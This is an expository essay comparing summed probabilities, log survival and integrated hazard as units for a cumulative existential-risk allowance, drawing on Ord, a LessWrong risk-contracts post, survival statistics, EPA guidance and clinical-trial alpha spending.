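# What a cumulative AI risk allowance is made of: summed probabilities, log survival or integrated hazard

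## What a cumulative risk allowance is, and why its unit is in doubt

A cumulative risk allowance is the total risk of catastrophe that someone has decided to accept over a stated span of time. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed one for humanity as a whole in *The Precipice* (2020). He wrote that humanity needs a "strict risk budget" for its entire future, and called this budget a "non-renewable resource" that the generations must share out with care. He meant the risk of existential catastrophe, which is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This includes extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation and an inescapable dystopia. Such a catastrophe can happen only once, which matters a good deal for the arithmetic of combining risks.

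Ord also estimated the risk humanity is running now. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), an interview from when his book came out, he put it at about one in six for this century. About ten percentage points of that came from artificial intelligence: he gave people an even chance of building something more intelligent than humanity within the century, and a one-in-five chance of losing control of the future if they did. A draw is the part of a risk allowance that one period or decision uses up, so if humanity had an allowance, this century's draw on it would be large.

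### Why a total, when a yearly limit is simpler

A yearly risk limit is easier to state, and it can be strict enough to keep the total risk small as well. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* starts from the risk bounds of the UK National Radiological Protection Board, accounts for the people who could live during the Earth's remaining billion years, and derives an acceptable probability of catastrophe far below 10⁻²² per year. Over a billion years, that adds up to less than one chance in ten trillion. The paper acknowledges that such a strict bound is controversial.

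Laxer limits lead to very different results. The Stern Review, the British government's 2006 report on the economics of climate change, put the chance of extinction at 0.1% per year. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, an essay replying to a critic of work on extinction risk, calculates that at this rate humanity would have about a 90% chance of surviving one century, but only a 0.7% chance of surviving 5,000 years and less than a one in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000. The essay calls the later figures much too gloomy, on the grounds that the yearly risk is unlikely to stay constant. But a constant 0.1% does imply them, and a government could keep to a limit of 0.1% per year and still run that much risk in total.

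Ord made the same point using risk per century. If humanity reduced existential risk to 1% per century and kept it there, it would last another 100 centuries on average, and *Homo sapiens* has already existed for about 2,000 centuries. He also said in the interview that if the natural risk of extinction had always been 1% per century, the species would have had almost no chance of surviving this long (it works out at about two in a billion), so the natural risk must have been much lower. At a risk of one in six per century, humanity would have slightly less than an even chance of surviving four centuries and about a 16% chance of surviving ten.

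Ord wanted the risk in each century to keep falling, fast enough for the total to stay small however long humanity lasts, and he gave a numerical schedule that would achieve this. A ceiling of 1% per century does not distinguish a future that is almost certain to end in catastrophe from one that is likely to escape it for good, because both can stay at or under 1% in every century.

*Planning on a (Risk) Budget (2021)*, a robotics paper on avoiding collisions in changing surroundings, puts both kinds of limit into one line:

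Pr(collision by time T) ≤ ρ₀ + δT

Here ρ₀ is the fixed part of the permitted risk and δ is the rate at which the permitted risk grows. A designer who cares about a single task sets δ to zero and sets ρ₀ to the highest probability of an accident she will accept during that task. A designer who cares about the long-run rate sets ρ₀ to zero and chooses δ, for instance as some probability per million steps. Ord's budget is the single-task kind, with the whole human future as the task. A long-run rate would not suit his purpose, because the permitted risk would keep growing. At 0.1% per year it would reach 100% after a thousand years, and every policy would satisfy the constraint from then on.

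With a single total, he could also compare work that lowers risk at different times. He describes the goal, which he calls existential security, as cutting the risk over all time by as many percentage points as possible. Some work lowers the risk in the next few decades, and other work, such as building more prudent institutions, lowers the risk after that.

A total also links the generations, since a century that takes large risks leaves less room for later ones. Ord has suggested a constitution for humanity that would commit each generation to its own diminishing share. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, doubts that people alive today can change the total much. He argues that they can lower the risk in their own century and perhaps in the next few, but probably can do less about the risk a million centuries from now. He adds that a seemingly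 small change in the total can require an enormous change in each period. Even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting another billion years requires a risk below two in a million per century. These are good reasons to be modest about what one generation can promise, but Ord's worry remains, because a long series of small risks is dangerous whether or not anyone controls the whole series. Thorstad concludes that existential risk is a hard problem of coordination between generations, and Ord's constitution is one attempt to solve it.

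### Two centuries at 10% each

If 100 copies of the world face a 10% risk of catastrophe in each of two centuries, 10 suffer a catastrophe in the first century and 90 avoid one. In the second century, 10% of those 90, or 9, suffer a catastrophe, which leaves 81.

Four probabilities describe this case. The *period risk* is the probability of catastrophe in a period, given that none has happened before it, and is 10% for both centuries. The *first-failure probability* is the probability, judged from the start, that the catastrophe happens in a particular period, which is 10% for the first century and 9% for the second. The *survival probability* (S) is the probability, judged from the start, that no catastrophe has happened by a given time. The *cumulative risk* is one minus the survival probability.

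| | First century | Second century |
|---|---|---|
| Period risk | 10% | 10% |
| First-failure probability | 10% | 9% |
| Survival probability at the century's end | 90% | 81% |
| Cumulative risk at the century's end | 10% | 19% |

The two first-failure probabilities add up to the cumulative risk of 19%. The two period risks add up to 20%, the *summed probability*, which overstates the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. The sum is too high because it applies the second century's 10% risk to the 10 worlds that had already ended in the first, and so counts one of them twice. With small risks the gap hardly matters. Two centuries at 0.1% each have a cumulative risk of 0.1999% and a summed probability of 0.2%. At Ord's one in six per century, the cumulative risk is 30.6% and the summed probability is 33.3%.

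Medical statisticians use the same quantities to predict patients' survival. Suresh, Severn and Ghosh (2022), in *Survival prediction models*, explain how to divide each patient's follow-up into intervals, predict the chance that a patient who reaches an interval will survive it, and use those predictions to find the probability of living beyond a given date. *Optimal designs for discrete-time survival models with competing risks*, which deals with patients who face several kinds of event at once, calculates the first-failure probability by multiplying the period's risk by the probability of surviving to the end of the previous period. In the two-century case, the first-failure probability for the second century is 10% of 90%, or 9%.

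For any number of periods, with period risks p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, the survival probability is

S = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

and the cumulative risk is 1 − S. When every period carries the same risk p, the cumulative risk is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is the form that Thorstad uses for a run of centuries.

The formula holds even if the risks in different periods depend on one another, so long as each p is conditional on survival so far. *Mechanisms and mediation in survival analysis* explains that a joint probability can always be written as a product of the probability for the first period, the probability for the second given the first, and so on. Suppose that the survivors of the first century learn from it and bring the risk in the second down to 5%. The second century's risk now depends on what happened in the first, but S is still 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5%. The formula gives the wrong answer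 if p is not conditional on survival. For example, if the period risk is 10% in both centuries, S is 81%. Using the second century's first-failure probability of 9% instead of its period risk would give 81.9%, which overstates humanity's chances.

### What is there to subtract?

Ord's phrase "non-renewable resource" suggests something like an oil field. If a field holds 19 million barrels and 10 million are extracted, 9 million are left, and everyone who measures correctly will agree on that. But if humanity accepts a cumulative risk of 19% over the two centuries and the first century runs its 10%, the amount left depends on the unit used to measure risk.

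Subtracting the first century's 10% risk from the plan's 19% total leaves 9% for the second century. Yet people alive at the start of the second century can run a 10% risk over that century without taking the total above 19%. Both figures are right. The 9% is the chance, judged from the start of the plan, that catastrophe comes in the second century, and the 10% is that chance given survival through the first. A percentage point of risk, unlike a barrel of oil, is apparently not the same size at the end of the plan as at the beginning.

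The first century's 10% risk is also hard to count because, for anyone alive to count it, the event did not happen. The survivors can fairly ask how much that risk reduced their own allowance. Ord's passage on the budget does not help much. He measures the total as accumulated risk, a percentage that must not climb towards 100, but does not explain how a generation would calculate the amount it uses.

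The phrase "risk budget" has no settled unit in other fields either. In *CENTRY*, Banerjee and Raju (2026) propose a method for monitoring AI systems in use. They define risk as expected harm, which is the size of each possible harm weighted by its probability. Their budget is the sum of three maxima, one each for the risk from a system's data, hardware and models, and each component uses part of it. They can add the maxima because they divide one system's expected harm into three shares, which they present as a working approximation and not as a claim about independent causes. Their budget covers the parts of one system and is measured in expected harm, whereas Ord's has to cover centuries and is measured as the probability of a single event that would leave no later centuries to count.

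A period may take its period risk out of the allowance, which is then a ceiling on the summed probability, and the two centuries use 20 points of it. It may instead take out minus the logarithm of its survival probability. The allowance is then a *log-survival stock*, equal to minus the natural logarithm of the lowest survival probability that humanity will accept. These amounts add up because the survival probabilities multiply, a property that *Universal Doomsday* (2013) uses to combine independent threats to a civilisation. A period may also take out an amount of danger that builds up continuously, which makes the allowance a ceiling on the *integrated hazard*, the total of the *hazard rate* over time. *Reduction techniques for survival analysis* (Piller, Orsini and colleagues, 2026) defines the hazard rate as the instantaneous risk of an event given that it has not happened yet. Or a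 period may take out nothing that lasts, because people who have survived face only the risks still ahead of them. The allowance is then a rule for choosing among those risks rather than a stock that gets used up.

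## Counting the allowance in added probabilities

The simplest way to track a cumulative risk allowance is to subtract each period's risk from it. A government that accepts a 10% total risk of catastrophe starts with ten percentage points. It subtracts one point for a year with a period risk of 1% and half a point for a year at 0.5%, and has to stop running risks when the allowance reaches zero.

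The summed probability overstates the cumulative risk, as the two-century case showed, but engineers, statisticians and regulators have good reasons for adding probabilities. The subtraction is easy to do and check, and the order of the draws makes no difference. An authority can also split the total among actors who never communicate with one another. If it gives each of a hundred laboratories a share of 0.1 percentage points and they all stay within their shares, the total risk cannot exceed 10%.

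### Why the sum never understates the risk

The sum of the period risks is never smaller than the cumulative risk. To prove this, let pᵢ be the risk in period i, fᵢ the probability that the first failure occurs in that period, and Sᵢ₋₁ the probability of surviving until that period begins.

fᵢ = Sᵢ₋₁ × pᵢ ≤ pᵢ, because Sᵢ₋₁ is at most 1.

A catastrophe that can happen only once falls in exactly one period, so 1 − S = f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ.

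Neither line assumes that the periods are independent. The general version, called Boole's inequality or the union bound, is that the probability of at least one of several events happening is at most the sum of their probabilities. It applies to any set of events, including dangers that several actors create at the same time. For two events, the exact probability is the sum minus the probability that both happen, so the sum alone is never too low.

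Suppose one of ten sealed vials holds a pathogen that would end civilisation, and nobody knows which. Two laboratories each open a vial, so each runs a 10% risk. If they open different vials, the combined risk is 20%. If each laboratory has its own set of ten, with one deadly vial in each set, the dangers are independent and the combined risk is 19%. If both take samples from the same vial, the combined risk is only 10%. Adding the two risks gives 20%, which is not too low in any of the three cases. Multiplying the two 90% survival chances gives a risk of 19%, which is too low when the laboratories open different vials from the same set. To get the right answer by multiplying in that case, an authority would have to know that the second laboratory's risk rises to one in nine once the first has opened a harmless vial. An authority that adds the risks doesn't need to know how the dangers are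 connected, because the sum is never less than the combined risk.

Control engineers rely on this. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) replaces a single limit on the chance that anything goes wrong with a separate limit for each thing that could, and requires these limits to add up to no more than the original one. Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014), in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, call the technique risk allocation and compare it to dividing up a scarce resource. In one of their examples, a small personal aircraft flies from Provincetown to Bedford by way of a scenic region, with less than a 1% chance of failing to complete the route. The planning software divides that 1% between the steps of the flight to keep the cost of the whole flight low, so it can use more of the allowance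 on steps where caution would add more to that cost.

The method also works for an endless sequence of periods. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) gives the i-th step a share of δ/2ⁱ, and the shares add up to the total, δ. With a 10% total, the first step gets 5 percentage points, the second 2.5, and the tenth about 0.01. Each step has to keep to its share whatever happened in earlier steps. A later generation that does so can change its plans in response to events without breaking the guarantee. Ord's constitution, with its diminishing share for each generation, could use the same schedule.

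### Tradeable risk contracts

In September 2016, SquirrelInHell, a user of the online forum LessWrong, proposed an allowance of this kind for the whole world in a post titled *Risk Contracts*, and admitted that the idea would sound crazy. People would hold and trade rights to endanger humanity, much as companies trade permits to emit carbon dioxide. Anyone could run an experiment that might destroy the world if they had bought enough of these rights to cover the risk.

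The author suggested in the discussion that each person alive in 2016 might receive a 10⁻¹⁵ chance of destroying the world. For about 7.4 billion people, the total comes to roughly one in 135,000. The holder of a contract subtracts the probability that each action will destroy the world, "using simple subtraction unless correlation between actions is very high", and must never let the balance fall below zero.

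The scheme was meant above all to bind people who build AI, and the AI systems they build. Anyone who creates an intelligent system must give it a share of their own allowance. The builder must first deduct the probability that the system will ignore its contract, because the rules treat any breach as equivalent to the destruction of the world. A builder who holds 5 × 10⁻¹², the balance in the post's sample contract, and puts the chance of a breach at 2 × 10⁻¹² can pass on at most 3 × 10⁻¹². If her estimate is above 5 × 10⁻¹², she cannot build the system.

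SquirrelInHell also worked out how much safety work this would take when AI systems build their own successors. Suppose each system passes on half its allowance, and one extra unit of safety work halves the risk that the successor breaks its contract. Every generation then needs one more unit than the last, so the total work grows with the square of the number of generations. If the first generation needs one unit, ten generations need 55 in total and a hundred need 5,050. The work becomes large but is finite at every step, and the chain can continue forever without exceeding the original allowance.

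A commenter asked why a shared total was needed when each person could weigh the benefits of an action against its risks. SquirrelInHell answered that many people acting separately might each think a one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying the world worth taking for a huge personal gain. If a thousand people took that chance independently, the probability of catastrophe would be about 63%. This seems to me the best argument in the thread for a common ceiling, and it applies whatever unit the allowance is measured in.

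The commenter also doubted that anyone could measure a probability as small as 10⁻¹². SquirrelInHell replied that upper bounds are enough. They do work with addition, because a sum of upper bounds is itself an upper bound. But SquirrelInHell's example was an extra module that checks an AI's code for flipped bits, a kind of fault engineers know how to count. Bounding the chance that a new system has dangerous goals would be much harder.

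### Error allowances for AI systems

CENTRY, the monitoring method of Banerjee and Raju, adds up limits on the expected harm from one AI system's data, hardware and models. Because these parts can interact, the allowance has to leave room for an error in the sum. If the limits are 4, 3 and 3 units of harm, and interactions could add at most one more unit, the total is guaranteed only to stay within 11. An operator who wants to guarantee a maximum of 10 has to lower the limits so that they sum to 9.

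The same paper also adds probabilities when it caps the chance that any part will exceed its limit over a series of future steps. With three parts, ten steps and a permitted total of 3%, an equal division gives each part 0.1% at each step. The operator must then subtract any error in the system's own probability estimates from each of the 30 shares, so smaller shares require more precise estimates. An error of 0.02 percentage points uses a fifth of each share, and an error of 0.1 points uses all of it.

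Other recent work uses fixed error allowances for AI systems that modify themselves, where an error means accepting a change that only appeared to be an improvement. *SGM* (2025) reserves part of the allowance before anyone sees a test's result, so the result cannot alter the amount deducted. It also notes that a positive chance of error at every attempt does not make an eventual error certain if the chances shrink fast enough for their sum to stay small. The same is true of Ord's longer series. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) notes that later updates get smaller shares of the allowance, so they may need larger samples to pass, and the system may miss improvements that a looser test would have accepted.

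*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) describes a method that keeps a running balance and subtracts a charge each round. By default, each round may use an equal share of whatever is left. The charge is the round's permitted error level divided by one more than the number of updates accepted so far, so after four accepted updates, a test at the 5% level reduces the balance by one percentage point. This discount for past successes would not suit an allowance for catastrophe, because a single failure ends the series.

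### Seven pulls of the trigger

The commenter's sharpest objection to risk contracts was to the subtraction itself. Take a six-chambered revolver with one bullet, and spin the cylinder before every pull. Seven pulls, counted one at a time, use 7/6 of an allowance of 1, so a player with that allowance would have to stop after six. Yet the chance of surviving all seven is about 28%. If the player counts the seven pulls as a single event, they use 1 − (5/6)⁷, or about 72%, and the allowance covers them easily. The commenter concluded that the scheme was "vulnerable to redefinitions". (The commenter also argued that survival refills the allowance, which is a separate objection.)

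Other groupings give other totals. If three pulls count as one event and four as another, they use 42% and 52%, or 94% together. A company would therefore have a reason to describe a year of dangerous experiments as one large programme, which would use less of its allowance. The amount counted could never fall below the true cumulative risk, because the union bound holds for groups of events as well as for single ones. The ceiling would still protect everyone else, but two companies that ran the same risk might use different amounts of their allowance.

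SquirrelInHell accepted the arithmetic and replied that the effect is negligible when the probabilities are small. How small do they have to be? Each period's charge exceeds its first-failure probability by pᵢ × (1 − Sᵢ₋₁), which is its risk applied to the worlds that have already ended. The union bound applies again here: 1 − Sᵢ₋₁ is at most the sum of the earlier period risks. So the whole overstatement is at most what we get by multiplying the risks of every pair of periods and adding up the results. If s is the summed probability, then s² contains each of those products twice, and therefore

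overstatement ≤ s²/2

The overstatement is at most s/2 as a fraction of the sum. Adding probabilities therefore wastes at most 5% of a 10% allowance and at most 0.5% of a 1% allowance. For the one in 135,000 that SquirrelInHell would have shared out, the waste is less than 0.0004% of the total, so the reply was correct for the numbers it discussed.

Larger allowances are another matter. In each row of this table, addition says that the allowance lasts ten years.

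| Allowance | Risk per year | Years by addition | Years by the product | Cumulative risk after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 10 | 10.05 | 0.996% |
| 10% | 1% | 10 | 10.5 | 9.56% |
| 50% | 5% | 10 | 13.5 | 40.1% |

With a 10% allowance, a government that adds yearly probabilities stops about six months early, which is surely less than the uncertainty in any estimate of the yearly risk. With a 50% allowance, it stops three and a half years early and leaves almost ten percentage points unused. Ord's estimate of the risk this century, one in six, equals the risk of one trigger pull in Russian roulette. Seven such centuries would match the commenter's example exactly, so SquirrelInHell's reply does not justify adding probabilities at the level of risk Ord thinks humanity faces.

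The limit of s²/2 also holds only if each period risk is the risk given survival so far. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a robot's steering is faulty, in which case it will scrape the wall along the whole length of a corridor. A designer who checks ten places along the corridor and counts 1% for each uses ten percentage points of the allowance on a risk of 1%, and with a hundred checks she would use a hundred. Ono and colleagues calculate that when N failures always happen together, the true risk falls short of the permitted total by (N − 1)/N of that total, which is nine-tenths for ten checks. *Collision Probabilities for Continuous-Time Systems Without Sampling [with Appendices]* (2020) likewise warns that dividing risk between time steps "can be severely conservative".

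The designer mistakenly counts the same fault more than once. A robot that has passed the first point without a scrape has sound steering, so its risk at the next point is zero and the correct total is the risk at one point. SquirrelInHell's exception for highly correlated actions deals with the same problem. Ono and colleagues think most practical cases are far from this extreme, because hitting an obstacle at one moment does not usually mean hitting one at other moments. They put the true risk at about 0.99% for independent failures and a 1% limit, but it is at least 0.995% if the shares use up the whole limit.

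### Where regulators stop adding

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to decide in practice how large a risk can be before simple formulas stop being good enough. Its 1989 guidance for Superfund sites, which are places contaminated with hazardous waste, explains how to estimate a person's lifetime risk of cancer. For a single chemical, the assessor multiplies the person's average daily intake by a slope factor, which converts intake into risk. EPA considers this straight-line formula valid only for estimated risks below 1%. Above that, assessors have to use what it calls the one-hit equation:

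risk = 1 − exp(−intake × slope factor)

When intake times slope factor is 0.01, the straight-line formula gives 1% and the one-hit equation gives 0.995%. At 0.5, they give 50% and 39%. At 2, the straight-line formula gives 200%, which cannot be a probability, while the one-hit equation gives 86%. RAIS, an online risk assessment tool hosted by Oak Ridge National Laboratory, applies the same rule and switches equations at 1%.

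EPA is more relaxed about adding the risks from different chemicals. It accepts simple addition when the total cancer risk is below 10%, because it considers the difference from the exact formula negligible. For two chemicals, the exact formula subtracts from the sum the probability that both would cause cancer in the same person. If the risks are independent, two chemicals at 5% each come to 10% by addition and 9.75% by the exact formula. Since EPA asks for results to one significant figure, an assessor would write 10% either way.

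The guidance also cautions that EPA's slope factors are often upper estimates, chosen so that the true value probably lies below them. The more of these an assessor adds, the more the total tends to overstate the risk, because the chemicals are unlikely to all be as dangerous as their upper estimates. This slightly weakens SquirrelInHell's defence of upper bounds. They keep the total from understating the risk, but a long list of them could use up an allowance while the real risk was still much lower.

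A threshold for cancer risk at a waste site does not establish one for human extinction, but it is roughly consistent with the table above. The error there is under half a percentage point at a total of 10% and almost ten points at 50%.

### Two different sums

Some of the confusion in the LessWrong thread arises because there are two sums. SquirrelInHell's rules subtract the probability that each action destroys the world, so the total charge is the sum of the period risks. In the discussion, however, SquirrelInHell described the charge as the fraction of the probability-weighted future that an action spoils. If the player measures that fraction from before the first pull, the charge is a first-failure probability. The second pull can kill only in the five-sixths of futures where the first did not, so it spoils 13.9% of the original total rather than 16.7%.

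| Pull | Period risks added so far | First-failure probability | First-failure probabilities added so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 13.9% | 30.6% |
| 3 | 50.0% | 11.6% | 42.1% |
| 4 | 66.7% | 9.6% | 51.8% |
| 5 | 83.3% | 8.0% | 59.8% |
| 6 | 100.0% | 6.7% | 66.5% |
| 7 | 116.7% | 5.6% | 72.1% |

The sum of the period risks can exceed 100% without any arithmetic error, because it is not the probability of any event. The sum of the first-failure probabilities exactly equals the cumulative risk, however large the risks are and however the player groups the pulls, so the regrouping objection does not apply to it.

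Statisticians already manage an allowance this way in clinical trials. Researchers look at the accumulating data several times, and at each look a useless drug may seem to work by luck. They want to keep the total chance of such a false alarm, known as α, to a fixed level such as 5%. Earlier methods required them to set the number of looks in advance, which was awkward if patients enrolled slowly or the monitoring committee wanted to meet more often. *Discrete Sequential Boundaries for Clinical Trials* (Lan and DeMets, 1983) removed this requirement. Researchers instead choose a schedule for how much of α they will have used by each stage of the trial, reaching the full amount at the end. At each look, they set the bar for success so that the chance of a useless drug first clearing it at that look equals the increase in the schedule since the previous look.

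That chance is a first-failure probability, with a false alarm in place of a catastrophe, so the amounts add up to exactly α. *Spending functions*, a guide to the method that uses the statistical package gsDesign, defines the amount spent so far as the running sum of these chances. Lan and DeMets gave three schedules. With α at 5%, the slowest has spent less than 0.6 percentage points by the middle of the trial, another has spent 2.5 and the fastest 3.1. The slowest makes an early stop unlikely, which suits a trial concerned with long-term effects, while the fastest makes an early stop more likely but reduces the trial's power to detect a real benefit.

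Their figures also show how much simple addition can overstate the total probability. Under the schedule that divides the allowance evenly, each of the five looks adds one percentage point to the chance of passing a useless drug. The bar falls from 2.33 standard deviations at the first look to 1.96 at the last. Taken separately, a useless drug's chances of clearing the five bars are about 1.0%, 1.3%, 1.7%, 2.1% and 2.5%. These add up to 8.6%, but the chance of clearing at least one bar is only 5%. The sum is too high because each look includes all the data from earlier looks, so lucky results that clear one bar often clear the next as well.

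Two features of the method would suit an allowance for humanity. Researchers need only the past and present looks to work out the current bar, so nobody has to predict how many will follow. Lan and DeMets also insisted on choosing the schedule before monitoring begins, and a generation bound by such a rule could not give itself a larger share. But statisticians can calculate each first-failure probability precisely because they know how the data would behave if the drug were useless, and nobody has a comparable model of the next ten centuries.

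The same danger also uses less of the allowance the later it comes, because each period's risk is multiplied by the probability that humanity survives to reach that period. On the seventh pull, the player faces the same one-in-six chance of death as on the first, but that pull uses only a third as much of the allowance. Suppose humanity divides a 50% allowance equally between ten centuries, so that each gets five percentage points of first-failure probability. The first century may run a period risk of 5%. The chance of surviving to the start of the tenth is 55%, so the tenth century may run a period risk of 9.1% (five points out of 55), almost twice that of the first, while using the same amount of the allowance.

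## Counting the allowance in the logarithm of survival probability

To work out its first-failure probability, a generation has to know how much risk every earlier generation ran. Logarithms make this unnecessary. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so taking minus the natural logarithm (ln) of the survival formula gives

−ln S = −ln(1 − p₁) − ln(1 − p₂) − … − ln(1 − pₙ)

A period with risk p uses up −ln(1 − p) of the allowance, and these amounts add up to exactly −ln S, where S is the probability of surviving all the periods. Accepting a cumulative risk of D means keeping S at or above 1 − D, so the total allowance is −ln(1 − D).

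For the two centuries at 10% each, the planned total risk of 19% becomes an allowance of −ln 0.81, or 0.2107. The first century uses −ln 0.9, or 0.1054, which leaves 0.1054. A balance of B permits the survivors a risk of 1 − e^(−B), which here is 10%, not the 9% they would get by subtracting percentages.

| Accepted cumulative risk (D) | Lowest survival probability | Log-survival stock | Years it lasts at 1% a year | Years by adding probabilities |
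|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 0.01005 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 90% | 0.1054 | 10.5 | 10 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.6931 | 69 | 50 |
| 90% | 10% | 2.3026 | 229 | 90 |

For small allowances the stock almost equals D, but at 90% it is more than two and a half times as large. Beyond that it grows by 2.3026 each time the lowest accepted survival probability falls by a factor of ten, to 4.61 for an allowance of 99% and 6.91 for 99.9%. An allowance of 100% is an infinite stock, because the lowest accepted survival probability is then zero. S cannot reach zero in a finite number of periods if each leaves some chance of survival. This makes sense, because someone who accepts a 100% risk has not set a limit. Under simple addition, a limit of 100% would still stop the roulette player after six pulls, when the chance of being alive is 33%.

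The player's total draw is also the same however the pulls are grouped. One pull draws −ln(5/6), or 0.1823, and seven draw 1.276. Counting all seven as a single event with a 72.1% risk also gives 1.276, as does adding the draws for three pulls (0.547) and four pulls (0.729). A company therefore could not lower its total draw by regrouping its experiments.

Simultaneous independent threats add up in the same way. *Universal Doomsday* considers a civilisation that faces N such threats and knows nothing about its chances against any of them, so it starts by assuming an even chance of surviving each. Its chance of surviving them all is then 2⁻ᴺ. Each threat uses 0.693 of the allowance, and ten use 6.93, a survival probability of about one in a thousand.

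The authority loses a safety margin because the logarithmic count is exact. If the two laboratories that open different vials from the same set each report 10%, their log draws convert to a combined risk of 19%, one percentage point below the true risk of 20%. The total is right only if the second laboratory reports its risk given that the first vial was harmless.

### Why it has to be a logarithm

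Apart from a choice of scale, the logarithm is the only measure that meets three conditions: the draw for a period depends only on that period's survival probability, the draws of successive periods add up to the draw of the whole stretch, and the draw changes continuously, without jumps, as the probability changes.

To see why, suppose a century with 90% survival draws one unit. Two such centuries have 81% survival, so 81% must draw two units, and 72.9% must draw three. Half a century with 94.87% survival must draw half a unit, because two in a row give 90%. By the same reasoning, 98.95% must draw a tenth of a unit. This determines the draw for every fraction of a unit, and the fractions lie so close together that a measure without jumps must follow the same rule between them. The draw is therefore the exponent that turns 0.9 into the survival probability, which is the logarithm of that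 probability to base 0.9.

In symbols, let g(s) be the draw of a period with survival probability s. The second condition is

g(s × t) = g(s) + g(t)

Writing each survival probability as e^(−x) and defining h(x) = g(e^(−x)) turns this into

h(x + y) = h(x) + h(y)

which is Cauchy's functional equation, named after the French mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy. He showed in 1821 that its only continuous solutions are h(x) = kx, where k is a constant. Hence g(s) = −k ln s. The constant sets the size of the unit and nothing else. With k = 1/ln 2, for example, the draw counts how many times the survival probability has halved, and a 50% allowance is a stock of exactly one.

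Replacing the continuity condition with the rule that a riskier period never draws less from the allowance than a safer one gives the same result. Georg Hamel proved in 1905 that other solutions exist if neither condition is imposed, but the points of their graphs are scattered over the whole plane, so nobody could use them to keep accounts.

The other two conditions rule out the units from the previous section. Period risks depend only on their own period, but they do not add up to the risk of the whole stretch. First-failure probabilities do add up to it, but they also depend on what happened in earlier periods. Log odds, ln(S/(1 − S)), resemble the log-survival stock but do not add up either. One century at 90% survival has log odds of 2.20, and two in a row have log odds of 1.45.

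So the case for the logarithm depends on whether the size of a draw should be independent of its place in the sequence. There are good reasons to think it should. Two generations that behave equally dangerously then use equal amounts of the allowance, and a generation needs to know only the balance it inherits, not how earlier generations ran it down. But the mathematics doesn't require this independence, and the main objection to the logarithm is directed at it.

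### Ord's falling schedule

Ord's schedule starts with a 1% risk in the first century and cuts the risk by a tenth each century after that, to 0.9%, 0.81% and so on without end. He calculates that humanity would have a 90.4598% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe.

| Centuries elapsed | Summed probability | Log draw | Cumulative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00% | 0.0101 | 1.00% |
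| 10 | 6.51% | 0.0654 | 6.33% |
| 50 | 9.95% | 0.0997 | 9.49% |
| Without end | 10.00% | 0.1003 | 9.54% |

The three units differ very little here because no century's risk exceeds 1%. Adding probabilities, the schedule uses the entire 10% allowance. In log survival, the allowance is 0.1054 and the schedule leaves 0.0051 unused, enough for one more risk of about 0.5%. In either unit, about 65% of the schedule's total risk comes in the first ten centuries, so most of it falls on people who live fairly soon.

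*Survival Strategies* (2008) converts an endless series of falling risks into "years at risk", the number of years at the starting level of risk that would give the same chance of survival. If each year's log draw is a fixed fraction b of the previous year's, this number is 1/(1 − b). At b = 0.6, surviving for ever is as likely as surviving two and a half years at the starting risk. For Ord's schedule, the figure is just under ten centuries, so humanity's whole future would use about as much of the allowance as a thousand years at a constant 1% per century.

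The chance of long-term survival depends heavily on how fast the risk declines. If the risk fell by a hundredth each century instead of a tenth, the period risks would add up to 100% and the chance of surviving forever would be 36.7%. Ord thinks a steady decline may take less effort than it seems, since better institutions and a better understanding of the dangers would also lower the risk in many later centuries. Humanity may also run out of new dangerous technologies to invent. Neither is certain, but a schedule of declining risk depends on something like them to work in practice.

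### When survival for ever is possible

Ord's schedule follows a general rule. If catastrophe is not certain in any period, the chance of surviving forever is positive exactly when the period risks add up to a finite number.

The proof uses the fact that a period's log draw is at least its risk p, and at most 2p when p is at most 50%. If the risks add up to infinity, so do the log draws, and S falls towards zero. If the risks have a finite sum, only a finite number of them can exceed 50%, and each of those has a finite draw because none is certain. The other draws add up to at most twice the sum of their risks. The total draw is therefore finite, and S stays above zero.

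The proviso matters because a schedule with one period at 100% risk and none afterwards has a finite sum of 100% but an infinite log draw, and nobody survives it. When no period has a 100% risk, the two units always give the same result on whether a schedule is sustainable in Ord's sense, meaning that its accumulated risk stops short of 100%.

They can still differ widely on how much risk a sustainable schedule involves. In another example, *Survival Strategies* considers data on a hard drive that has a 50% chance of surviving each year. The owner adds another independent copy every year, so the chance of losing every copy is 50% in the first year, 25% in the second and 12.5% in the third. The schedule comes to only 1.79 years at risk, and the data has a 29% chance of lasting for ever, even though the yearly risks add up to 100%.

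Catastrophe can be certain to come eventually even if the risk keeps falling towards zero. Suppose the risk is 1% in the first century, a half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third and so on. These risks fall too slowly for their sum to be finite, so the probability of surviving forever is zero. But the cumulative risk would be only about 13% after a million centuries, and would take about 7 × 10²⁹ centuries to reach 50%. A constant risk can be acceptable if the future has an end. A risk of one in 100 trillion per year, kept up for a trillion years, comes to a cumulative risk of about 1%. Whether the sum is finite matters in the limit, but a civilisation that expects to last for a finite time has more use for the size of the total.

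### Equal draws and unequal losses

A fall in survival probability from 100% to 90% is a loss of ten percentage points, a fall from 50% to 45% is a loss of five, and a fall from 10% to 9% is a loss of one. Each uses 0.1054 of the allowance. A critic can fairly object that a unit treating a ten-point loss and a one-point loss as equal does not measure what people care about.

One reply is that the stock records how much of the allowance has been used and isn't meant to measure what each draw is worth. Someone can record that two purchases cost the same without believing they were equally worthwhile. If humanity only wants to keep the cumulative risk at or below D, it needs to know only whether the draws so far add up to more than −ln(1 − D). Counting in logarithms gives the correct answer in every case, whatever a draw is worth.

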